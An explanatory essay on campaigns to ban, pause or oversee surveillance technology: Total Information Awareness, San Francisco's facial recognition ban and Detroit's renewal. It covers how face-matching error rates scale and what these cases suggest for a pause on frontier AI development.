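# Campaigns to ban or pause surveillance technology, and what they suggest for a pause on AI development

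## Surveillance technology, moratoria and the AI pause

Campaigns against surveillance technology try to stop governments and companies from building, buying or using systems that identify and track people. The modern campaigns began in 2003, when the US Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find signs of terrorism in personal records. Since then, city councils, state legislatures and the European Union have restricted facial recognition and related tools, and a few companies have voluntarily stopped selling them. Some of those restrictions remain in force. Lawmakers repealed others, let them expire, or added so many exceptions that policing changed little.

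Since 2023, other campaigners have called for an AI pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in training more capable AI models. The older campaigns against surveillance technology made a comparable request, asking institutions to give up a useful tool, sometimes while their neighbours or competitors kept theirs.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces. One-to-one matching, or verification, checks whether a face belongs to a particular person, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. One-to-many matching, or identification, searches a database for faces that resemble the one in the image. Nearly all the campaigns concern one-to-many matching, but a carelessly drafted law can restrict both. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the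 US Congress, warns that a broad definition might accidentally restrict phone unlocking, while a narrow one might miss later versions of the technology.

Both jobs go through the same steps, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains well in plain language. The software first finds a face in the picture, then crops and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network turns that small picture into a list of numbers, called the template. Developers train the network on labelled photos of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until two photos of the same person give similar templates and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. A short piece of code then measures how close two templates are and produces a single number, the match score.

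A match score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces belong to one person, because each developer uses its own scale (some run from 0 to 1, at least one from 0 to 19,000). To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold and treat every score above it as a match. Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in the talk *Face Recognition* (2026) that this choice belongs to the system's owner and implements a policy. No threshold removes both kinds of error. A low one produces more false positives, where the software matches two different people, and a high one produces more false negatives, where it misses a genuine match.

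Even a very low error rate can produce many errors when the database is large. Call the false match rate f: the chance that the software wrongly matches photos of two different people. One comparison goes right with probability 1 − f. A search through N stored faces makes N comparisons, and for a person who is not in the database every one of them has to go right. If the comparisons are independent, that happens with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

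P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

which is roughly N × f as long as that product is small.

Grother's example is a casino that keeps 500 known cheats on file and uses software with a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false matches. If the casino had 50,000 people on file instead, the chance per visitor would rise to nearly 5%, and it would get about 490 false matches a day. If ten real cheats walked in and the software spotted them all, 49 of every 50 alerts would still be false.

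Less accurate software is likely to produce a false match with far fewer people enrolled. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, Daugman calculates that a false match rate of one in a thousand gives an 18% chance of a false match against 200 enrolled people, 86% against 2,000 and 99.995% against 10,000. In a real deployment at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the system had generated thousands of false positives, and in December 2023 it barred the company from using facial recognition for five years.

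The formula does not fit every product. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most search algorithms compare the new face with each stored face in turn, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows. Operators can also limit false positives by raising the threshold. The National Academies explain that it need not go up by much, because the best score among strangers rises slowly with the size of the database, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. This does not work for identical twins, who score so high against each other that a threshold strict enough to separate them would lose too many genuine matches.

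So far this describes systems that raise alerts automatically, such as live facial recognition, which scans a camera feed as people pass. These systems need a threshold because nobody could review a list of candidates for every passer-by. A detective searching with a saved image from a shop camera usually doesn't use one. NPL (2025), a test report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes two settings for such a search, the number of top matches to return and the minimum similarity a face needs to be listed. The National Academies observe that criminal investigators usually leave the minimum similarity at zero, so the software returns the most similar faces in order, even if the person isn't in the database. In that case every name on the list is wrong, and avoiding a mistaken arrest depends on the human reviewer.

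Grother describes an arrangement in between at Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. A first search at a high threshold may return nothing, and the investigator can then lower the threshold until some leads appear. Either way the reviewer has a hard job, and a bigger database makes it harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that as a database grows, the scores of strangers rise while the scores of genuine matches barely change, so the best wrong candidate looks more and more like the suspect. Grother's talk covers two men whom police arrested after wrong matches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

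Facial recognition is nonetheless very accurate on good photographs. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry among 12 million mugshots in 99.9% of searches, and error rates for one vendor's products had been halving about every year since 2017. The technology is less reliable on bad photographs. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, it failed to identify the perpetrators even though government databases held their photos. When researchers tried again ten years later, every algorithm they tested matched one of the surveillance images, but none matched another that was blurred, shadowed and shot from above.

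This progress weakens campaigners' objections to the software's mistakes but strengthens the objection to being identified at all. Objections to mistakes have persisted because of higher error rates for some demographic groups, which were central to the arguments in San Francisco and Detroit.

### Licence plate readers and predictive policing

A licence plate reader is a camera, on a pole or a police car, that photographs passing vehicles. Software reads each plate and stores it with the time and place in a searchable database. Police can set an alert for a stolen car or look up where a car has been over the past few weeks, and agencies that share a network can search each other's cameras. Misreadings happen, but a plate is a registered code and much easier to identify than a face. The main complaint is that the database records the movements of everyone who drives past.

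Predictive policing software uses past records, such as crime reports and arrests, to forecast where crimes will happen or who is likely to be involved in them. Police use these forecasts to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. Critics argue that the records partly reflect where officers were already looking, so a forecast can send them back to the same streets, where they make more arrests and add more records.

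### Five forms of restriction

People often use "ban" for any rule against a technology, which hides differences that determine how long the rule lasts. Strictly, a ban is a prohibition with no end date. A moratorium is a prohibition meant to be temporary, ending on a certain date or when some condition is met. A sunset clause ends a law automatically on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A surveillance oversight ordinance is a local law that requires a public vote or report before an agency buys or uses surveillance technology, but it prohibits nothing by itself. A voluntary pause is a company's own decision to stop selling, training or deploying something.

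| Form | Who can end it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The lawmakers who passed it, or a court or higher government that overrides them | It stays in force |
| Moratorium | The same people, ahead of schedule | It ends on its date; if it depends on a condition, it runs until the condition is met |
| Sunset clause | Lawmakers, by renewing the law or deleting the clause | The law that contains it lapses |
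| Surveillance oversight ordinance | The council, by repealing it; the council can also approve each request | Where the ordinance requires a vote, the agency cannot go ahead; where it requires only a report, the agency can proceed once it has reported |
| Voluntary pause | The company, alone and at any time | It continues, but outsiders usually have no means of enforcing it |

The right-hand column matters most, because legislatures are busy and often do nothing. Opponents of a ban need a majority to repeal it, whereas campaigners for a moratorium with an end date must win the vote again to extend it, perhaps years later and without the scandal that helped them the first time.

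The forms also overlap, since a moratorium with a fixed end date is in effect a ban with a sunset clause. A sunset clause can help campaigners when it is in a law that permits surveillance, because the permission expires unless it is renewed. Many statutes instead restrict only particular uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as continuous tracking, while Oregon and New Hampshire prohibit facial recognition only in combination with police body cameras. Portland, Oregon, goes further and restricts private entities as well as public ones.

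Any of these can fail through substitution, when the buyer switches to another product or supplier that does the same job. A rule against one vendor does little if another sells the same search, and police barred from using their own city's software may still be able to ask a neighbouring force to run the image.

### What an AI pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. To train one, a company runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts an enormous set of internal numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training improves its ability to follow instructions, write code and carry out tasks. The company can then copy the resulting files and run the model for millions of users. An AI pause would halt or slow the training of models more capable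 than today's, through a company's own decision, a national law or a treaty. Proposals differ in scope, but their core demand is to stop or delay the next model, and existing ones could stay in use. A pause would therefore intervene earlier than most surveillance law does. A city that bans facial recognition stops its own police from using a finished product but leaves the developer free to improve it for everybody else. The closest precedent is Total Information Awareness, where Congress targeted the research itself.

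### The questions put to each case

The same questions apply to each of the seven cases. Did the campaigners ask for an end to research, to purchases, or only to some uses? Who joined them, and did the coalition reach beyond civil liberties groups? Which harm cases did they use? (A harm case is a documented injury to identifiable people, such as the arrests of Williams and Parks.) How did the industry respond? What is the current status of the restriction, which may have changed greatly since it passed?

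In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, an explainer for the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie (2020) cited company moratoria and local bans as evidence that the advance of facial recognition was "not inevitable at all". Lawmakers have since undone some of the restrictions from that period, and it would have been hard to tell in 2020 which ones would last.

The seven cases are not a random sample. They are useful to compare because they are well documented and turned out differently. The full pool is far larger, since the Congressional Research Service counts at least 18 states that considered regulating police use of facial recognition in the past five years alone. Campaigns that collapsed before a council vote and bans that nobody challenged are probably under-represented, because they leave few records. The cases are also not independent, since campaigners reuse draft ordinances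 from city to city and companies learn what to expect. Cities that went different ways usually differed in several respects at once, including crime, local politics and the year of the vote. A feature common to the restrictions that lasted may therefore be the reason they lasted, or it may only have been present alongside the real reason. The cases can suggest causes, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to prove them.

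## Total Information Awareness, a research programme defunded in 2003

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research programme at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Congress acted against the research itself. In February 2003 it made the programme's funding conditional on a report, and in September it withdrew the funding. But it made an exception for secret intelligence work, where some of the research continued under new names.

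### What DARPA was building

DARPA created an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. The idea was that terrorists preparing an attack leave traces when they enter the country, receive money, rent trucks and call each other, but each event is recorded in a different database, where it looks harmless. *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from March 2003, describes the intended method. Analysts would imagine a particular attack and make a template of the activities needed to carry it out. Software would search for people whose records fitted the template, and analysts would narrow the results in several rounds.

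The office managed 16 research efforts. Genisys was meant to join old and new databases so that analysts could query them together. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was research on finding connections between people, organisations, places and things. Human Identification at a Distance was research on recognising people by face or gait, and Genoa II developed software to help analysts and officials reason together about a threat. Strictly, "TIA" was the $10 million project to combine these pieces into a prototype. The office's whole budget request for 2003 was $137.5 million, which is why officials and critics quoted different sums.

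DARPA expected the prototype to take three to five years. Meanwhile, according to the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), its tests used only invented data or intelligence that the government already held legally. That intelligence could include information about Americans, because an Army intelligence centre at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, tested the tools on whatever data existing law allowed it to see.

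### Exposure and the left-right coalition

The programme had attracted little notice when the New York Times published Markoff's *Pentagon Plans a Computer System That Would Peek at Personal Data* (2002) on 9 November. Five days later, in *You Are a Suspect* (2002), the newspaper's conservative columnist William Safire told readers "here is what will happen to you" and said their card purchases, prescriptions, emails and school grades would go into a government file. He predicted this would happen "in the next few weeks", which was wrong by years. But the plan to search private records was real, and even the programme's defenders acknowledged that DARPA wanted to test commercial data.

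Poindexter was an easy target. In 1990 a jury convicted him of misleading Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's aides secretly sold missiles to Iran and used the proceeds to arm rebels in Nicaragua. An appeals court later overturned the verdict. His office also had a logo showing an eye on top of a pyramid shining a beam across the globe, above the Latin for "knowledge is power". The office dropped the logo within weeks, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2003).

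On 18 November campaigners sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2002), urging them to stop further development of TIA. The signatories included the ACLU, the American Library Association and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, but also the Libertarian Party and Phyllis Schlafly of the conservative Eagle Forum. A longer letter with only nine signatories, among them the American Conservative Union and Americans for Tax Reform, followed in January on the website of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2003). The signatories asked Congress to prohibit the development of TIA or, failing that, to impose a moratorium while Congress investigated.

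Members of both parties in Congress also opposed the programme. *'Orwellian' Data-Mining Program Draws Fire From All Sides* (Mittelstadt, 2002) quoted criticism from Dick Armey, the departing Republican majority leader in the House, and from the Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted Congress to act "before the genie is out of the bottle".

DARPA had not run the system on the public, so nobody could point to a person it had wrongly accused. Safire and the coalition put the reader in the victim's place instead. This probably helped hold such a mixed group together, because Mittelstadt's list of records at stake included medical files, magazine subscriptions and gun purchases, and most people could find something on it that they wanted to keep private. But the whole argument rested on predictions about an unfinished system, and its builders could deny those predictions.

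### The case for the programme

The defenders' strongest evidence was the trail left by the hijackers of 11 September 2001. *Big Brother and Another Overblown Privacy Scare*, a magazine column Taylor wrote during the first uproar, summarised the findings of a task force sponsored by the Markle Foundation. Checking airline ticket buyers against the government's watch list would have flagged two of the 19 hijackers in August 2001. Their addresses could have led to three more, phone records to another five, and a shared frequent-flier number to an eleventh.

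Taylor also argued that Poindexter's job was to develop technology, not set policy, so Congress could decide later what to allow. City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, a longer defence, added that the government could already obtain most of these commercial records without a warrant. It also argued that DARPA was building in protections, such as logging every search and hiding names until the evidence justified revealing them.

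The hijacker example, however, supports a simpler method than TIA's. It starts from two names already on a list and follows their connections, whereas TIA was also meant to find unknown suspects by looking for patterns. The Markle task force itself doubted the pattern-based method because of the number of innocent people it would flag.

The Congressional Research Service tried to quantify the problem of false leads. It imagined a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists, and software that flags 30% of the terrorists and 30% of everybody else. That gives 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 false leads, or about 200 investigations for each terrorist found. The briefing calls these assumptions optimistic, but they aren't. Software that flags the same share of both groups does no better than drawing names at random, which would also find about one terrorist in every 200 investigations.

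Software that caught 90% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would do much better, producing 4,500 real leads and 9,950 false ones, which investigators could handle. But false alarms increase with the number of people searched, and face searches cover more people. A false alarm rate of 1% among 300 million people means 3 million false alarms. The briefing cites the same figure from computer experts who imagined a highly accurate system applied to the whole country.

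DARPA replied that it would never search everybody at once, and that a person would become a suspect only after several separate checks. Nobody knew whether this would work. City Journal complained that the research was meant to find out, and that the campaigners wanted to stop it first. Lisa Dean of the conservative Free Congress Foundation took the opposing view, telling Mittelstadt that once the government had such a system in place, "it's not going to go away". The dispute was about whether Congress could build the tool and still control its use.

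### From a reporting duty to a cut-off

On 23 January 2003, the Senate voted unanimously for an amendment from Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, Government Technology reported. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record under *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), would stop research money for Total Information Awareness after 60 days unless the defence secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence sent Congress a joint report on the programme's spending, schedule, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. The president could waive the deadline by certifying that a report was impracticable and that stopping would endanger national security. The version that became law in February allowed 90 days.

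The amendment also barred agencies from deploying any component of TIA, or transferring it to another agency, until Congress had passed a law authorising that step and a separate appropriation to pay for it. It made exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence gathered wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not "United States persons", a category that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. If Congress did nothing, the research could continue, but no agency could use the system on the American public.

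The Pentagon delivered its report on the last permitted day, 20 May. It had renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, explaining that the old name gave some people the impression that the system was for compiling dossiers on US citizens. The report met the condition, so funding continued. The Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows that the defence spending bill the House passed in July kept the limits on deployment and left the research alone. The Senate's version removed the funding.

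One of Poindexter's smaller projects, FutureMAP, had helped sponsor an online futures market where traders would buy and sell contracts on events in the Middle East. Such markets often predict elections well, and DARPA hoped they could also predict terrorist attacks. But the site's examples included the assassination of a foreign leader, and senators described it as government-sponsored betting on murder. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) announced the project's end on 29 July. Poindexter resigned in August, and Route Fifty's *In his resignation, Poindexter defends projects* (2003) reported that he blamed the political climate and ignorance about his programmes in his resignation letter.

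In September, House and Senate negotiators adopted the Senate's position. They ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately and let it keep only four of the office's projects, which covered disease surveillance, wargaming and translation. "The lights are out," Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), adding that the discovery of the betting site had given him more incentive. He was already pressing to end the programme when the site was discovered, so the scandal probably hastened the result more than it caused it.

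At a Pentagon advisory meeting that month, researchers on the programme said instead that it had died largely because DARPA failed to explain its uses and safeguards, according to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003). DARPA did explain the programme badly in 2002, but by September 2003 Congress had had the May report, which covered the safeguards, for four months.

### Where the research went

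Section 8131 of the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*, the 2004 defence appropriations act, barred spending on TIA under either name and on any successor programme at DARPA or any other federal agency. The ban extended to the individual components that DARPA had developed. On its face, it would still have applied if the work had been renamed or moved to another office.

However, the same section exempted a programme for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which was described in a classified annex and paid for from the intelligence budget. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, repeats the exemption in the conferees' explanation. Congress limited where agencies could deploy these tools, much as the Wyden amendment had, but the new wording allowed foreign intelligence work against anyone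 who was not a US citizen, including permanent residents, whom the earlier law had protected.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2003 page *Total/Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA)* said it was too early to tell whether the programme was truly dead. In 2004 the Associated Press reported that some of its projects had gone to intelligence offices, and that Congress had left intact a similar $64 million programme at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a little-known intelligence research office. The Slashdot user unassimilatible quoted the report in *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*.

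In February 2006, the reporter Shane Harris revealed the details in *TIA Lives On*, a National Journal article based on internal emails, contract documents and unnamed intelligence sources. Two of the most important components had moved to ARDA, which was based at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. One was the prototype that tied the other tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, had a $19 million contract to build it, and after the vote an executive there wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward". The project would now be called Basketball. A Pentagon document later described Basketball in the exact words of the original TIA contract.

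The other component, Genoa II, became Topsail. A contractor won $3.7 million for work on it in October 2005, two years after Congress had supposedly ended the programme. In early 2006 an Air Force laboratory told Harris that it was cancelling Topsail for lack of funds. Basketball had money until at least September 2004, and Harris could not establish what happened to it after that.

This does not prove that anyone broke the law. Both projects fitted the public description of the exempt programme fairly well, but only people cleared to read the annex could check whether it covered the projects.

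The cut-off ended the visible programme. DARPA's office closed, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) still called TIA "now-discontinued". DARPA also gave up Human Identification at a Distance. City Journal reported with disapproval that computer scientists had become afraid to work on security projects that might set off a privacy scandal, though campaigners may well have seen this as a gain.

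Defunding stopped only part of the research, and some of what stopped was work the campaigners might have wanted to keep. According to a Slate article quoted by EFF, the research on privacy protection was not among the parts that moved to the classified budget. Oversight also weakened. The Wyden amendment had required the Pentagon to explain the programme to Congress in a public report, but after the funding ended, people learned about the surviving projects from a journalist with leaked emails.

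It is still unclear whether the relocated tools ever searched Americans' records. Harris's documents did not show that the NSA used them in its eavesdropping inside the United States, by then a scandal, and officials would not discuss it. At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's programmes were "going on somewhere else". The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, said he would like to answer in closed session.

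## San Francisco and Detroit, a ban won and a ban refused

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to forbid its own police to use facial recognition. In September 2020 Detroit's council voted to keep paying for its police department's facial recognition software, even though the first publicly known wrongful arrest that began with a face search had happened there. Both campaigns asked for less than the opponents of Total Information Awareness had, because they sought to end police use of a product but not the research behind it.

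### The San Francisco ordinance

San Francisco's ban is one subsection of a long law on surveillance technology in general, the Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019). The subsection makes it unlawful for any city department to obtain, keep, access or use face recognition technology, or any information obtained from it. The rule on information, which EFF advises campaigners to include in any ban, stops employees from asking someone else to run the search. A department that receives a match it did not ask for does not violate the ban, provided it records this in its annual report.

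Most of the ordinance concerns other technology, including licence plate readers, security cameras, gunshot detectors, devices that track phones and software that forecasts crime. A department needs approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, before it seeks money for such a system, buys or borrows one, uses it in a new way or arranges to receive data from someone else's system. The department first writes an impact report covering cost, effects on civil liberties and the experience of other governments. A committee of city officials then drafts a policy for the technology and makes a recommendation at a public hearing before the board votes. Under the stated standard, the benefits must outweigh the costs and the use must not have a disparate impact on any community. Departments could keep using technology they already owned while they waited for a vote.

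The ordinance covers only the city government, so shops and landlords can still use facial recognition. The ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves in investigations and prosecutions by certifying that they need a particular technology and that compliance would obstruct their work, and they do not have to explain how. Any department can skip the approval process for up to seven days in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This exception probably does not extend to facial recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter".

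Enforcement is weak. The board dropped a draft clause that would have made knowing misuse a misdemeanour. Members of the public can sue for a court order, but they must first give the city 30 days to correct the problem.

The drafters also made the mistake that the Congressional Research Service warns about. They defined face recognition as any process that helps identify or verify a person by the face, which covered the face-unlock feature on city-issued phones. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 for *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), which lets departments keep such devices if they need them for other purposes, cannot delete the feature and do not use it.

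The same amendment narrowed the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and added those words to the half of the ban that covers information. Read literally, that half might now cover only results from the city's own software, which the police are not allowed to have. The department has not relied on this reading, and has admitted that asking outside agencies for searches broke the law.

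### Campaigners and opponents

The ordinance's author was Aaron Peskin, a member of the board. VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) reported a first vote of 8–1, with Catherine Stefani dissenting because the amendments had not answered her questions about public safety. An amended version passed 10–1 in June, and Mayor London Breed let it become law without her signature. The police officers' union did not attend the committee hearing, but Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law* reported that the union emailed supporters a form letter and that Peskin received many identical copies. The police department said it had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, so the ban did not end any current use of it.

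More than two dozen groups supported the ordinance, according to the ACLU of Northern California. They included Color of Change, the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the Coalition on Homelessness and the Transgender Law Center. The Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power, was the only one from outside the left and the civil liberties movement. The coalition was much narrower than the one against Total Information Awareness, but Democrats held every seat on the board.

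In its statement, the coalition objected to face surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with a healthy democracy". It warned that the technology would discourage political activity, worsen discriminatory policing and expose people to immigration enforcement. Neither the statement nor the findings written into the ordinance mention wrong matches.

The campaign also had no local victim of facial recognition. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the city's review of its policy to Denise Green, whom police stopped at gunpoint in 2009 after a licence plate reader misread her plate. An appeals court revived her lawsuit in 2014. The ordinance put licence plate readers under the approval rule but did not ban them.

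### Three tests of bias

Accuracy was much more prominent outside the coalition's statement. MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* reported that Peskin and other local legislators cited the risk of misidentification, especially of minorities.

Campaigners often cited *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone and sex. The software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in 20.8% to 34.7% of cases, depending on the company, but got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong in at most 0.8%.

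The task was to guess whether a face was male or female, not to match one face with another. Campaigners often confused the two tasks. When the privacy group Secure Justice sued San Francisco in 2024, its complaint cited error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women as evidence that the software struggles to identify them, according to ID Tech Wire's *Advocacy group sues San Francisco over allegedly illegal use of facial recognition*. The study is good evidence that developers had tested their products badly on some groups, but it did not measure how often a police search names the wrong person.

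In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%, but the test involved more than 13 million comparisons, so the false match rate per comparison was about two in a million. Eleven of the 28 were people of colour, who made up a fifth of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to be wrongly matched, 11 or more of the 28 would have been people of colour about 1.5% of the time.

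Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when police should use 99%. This was a fair point about the ACLU's results but less reassuring about police practice, because customers could keep the default.

The most thorough study came out in December 2019, seven months after San Francisco's vote. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches of mugshots, Black women had the highest false positive rates. But the results varied widely, and some of the most accurate search algorithms had no measurable gap in false positives. Opponents of bans could therefore cite the study too, to argue that cities should choose better software.

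### How the bans and the model law spread

Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a ban in June 2019, and Oakland and Berkeley followed within months. A larger wave of bans came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. In June, Boston banned city use, and several large technology companies announced limits on selling the software to police. Austin acted that month through a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. In the Washington Post, MacMillan (2024) quoted a local campaigner who said the outcry had suddenly made long-discussed reforms possible. Portland, Oregon, passed its broader ban on public and private use in September.

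About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Five more municipalities passed bans in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, when Virginia and New Orleans reversed theirs. In May 2024 MacMillan put the total at 21 cities or counties plus Vermont, using figures from the Security Industry Association, which represents vendors. The association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with any kind of facial recognition law. Some of those laws only set conditions, so by its count there were at most 23 local bans at the end of 2025.

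The approval rule in San Francisco's ordinance spread separately. In 2016 the ACLU launched its Community Control Over Police Surveillance campaign, with a model surveillance oversight ordinance that cities could adapt. New York was the fourteenth city to pass one, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*, and 25 cities had done so by 2021, according to Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). Urbana, Illinois, joined them in August 2026, when it began requiring council approval for new police technology, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.

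Oversight laws depend heavily on the people who run them. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, report that the officials implementing Seattle's 2017 ordinance did not regard any of the city's surveillance tools as algorithmic, although several used machine learning, including facial recognition. Oakland gave oversight to a commission of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit later accused the city of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

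### Detroit keeps its software

Detroit's police had already built their system when the campaign began. Project Green Light started in 2016 with cameras at eight petrol stations, and several hundred businesses had joined by 2020. Business owners pay for the equipment, which streams video to a police centre. According to Pandey and Saxena, the department bought facial recognition from DataWorks Plus in 2017 without public input or a council vote. After protests, the city's civilian police board adopted a policy in September 2019 that prohibited live facial recognition and limited searches to still images in cases of violent crime or home invasion.

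The contract came up for renewal on 29 September 2020. Tawana Petty, an organiser who had campaigned against the system for years, told the council that the technology was racially biased. She said that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit, where more than three quarters of residents are Black, was using it on its own people. Councillor James Tate replied that crime victims wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. The council voted 6 to 3 to renew the contract, at a cost of about $220,000.

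Pandey and Saxena argue that the process reduced Petty's objection to a preference, which the council could outweigh with another. That describes the meeting well, but Tate was answering Petty's objection. People in violent neighbourhoods have an interest in having crimes solved as well as in being free from surveillance, and elected officials have to weigh the two.

The campaigners in Detroit had better evidence of harm than those in San Francisco. The arrest of Robert Williams, the city's best-known case of harm, had been national news since June. That month the police chief, James Craig, publicly admitted that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if his officers used it alone, though he meant this as a defence of having humans check the results.

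Several differences between the cities could explain the different outcomes. Detroit's homicide rate in 2019 was roughly nine times San Francisco's. Detroit's police were using the software and could point to cases, while San Francisco's had no current use to defend. Detroit's council was also voting on a contract for an existing service. One comparison cannot show which of these differences decided the result, but together they suggest that a ban is much easier to pass before the police depend on the tool.

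The organising did produce an oversight ordinance in 2021, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before Detroit's police deploy new surveillance technology. Like San Francisco's law, it has an emergency exception, but it lets the police decide what counts as an emergency, which San Francisco's law defines. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope".

### Wrongful arrests and the 2024 settlement

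Williams's case began with a theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. An examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a still from the security video against a database that included driving licence photos. Williams's old licence photo came up ninth on the list, and the examiner picked it as the best match. Detroit police then put his photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor chose Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

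The errors here were mostly human. The software ranked candidates, as it always does, and the line-up looked like independent confirmation but reused the same picture. The search also ran on the state's system, so cancelling Detroit's contract would not have prevented it unless the city had also refused outside results.

Detroit police have wrongly arrested at least two other people after facial recognition searches. They accused Michael Oliver of grabbing and breaking a phone in 2019, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The 2019 policy would have ruled out a search over stolen watches, but not the search that led to Woodruff's arrest.

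MacMillan counted seven wrongful arrests nationwide by May 2024, and six of the people were Black. These are only the known cases, in which the person learned about the face search and sued. Investigators rarely mention these searches in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about them.

In June 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit, paying him $300,000 and accepting new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a search followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold the line-up. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour and to audit cases since 2017 in which a face search contributed to an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

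These rules address the specific failure and would probably have prevented all three arrests if officers had followed them, but they still let police use the tool. One man's lawsuit led to some of the strictest US limits on how police use matches, after the council had rejected campaigners' demand for a ban.

### The police case for the tool

Police argue that a facial recognition match is a lead, like an anonymous tip, that needs other evidence to support it. ABA Journal cites nearly 3,000 arrests that followed face searches in New York over five and a half years. The Security Industry Association also lists cases involving missing children, human trafficking and sexual offenders among the technology's uses. When Milwaukee's police gave up the technology in 2026, CBS 58's *Milwaukee police ban facial recognition technology after community pushback* quoted a critic who called a total ban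 "kind of shortsighted".

The Austin searches that MacMillan uncovered show how a lead is supposed to work. A neighbouring force's software identified Tyrell Johnson as a suspect in an armed robbery. Prosecutors then cited a matching hand tattoo and a social media video in which he wore the robber's clothes. Johnson said he was innocent and was awaiting trial when MacMillan wrote. If prosecutors are right, the software helped solve a serious crime with little harm to anyone else.

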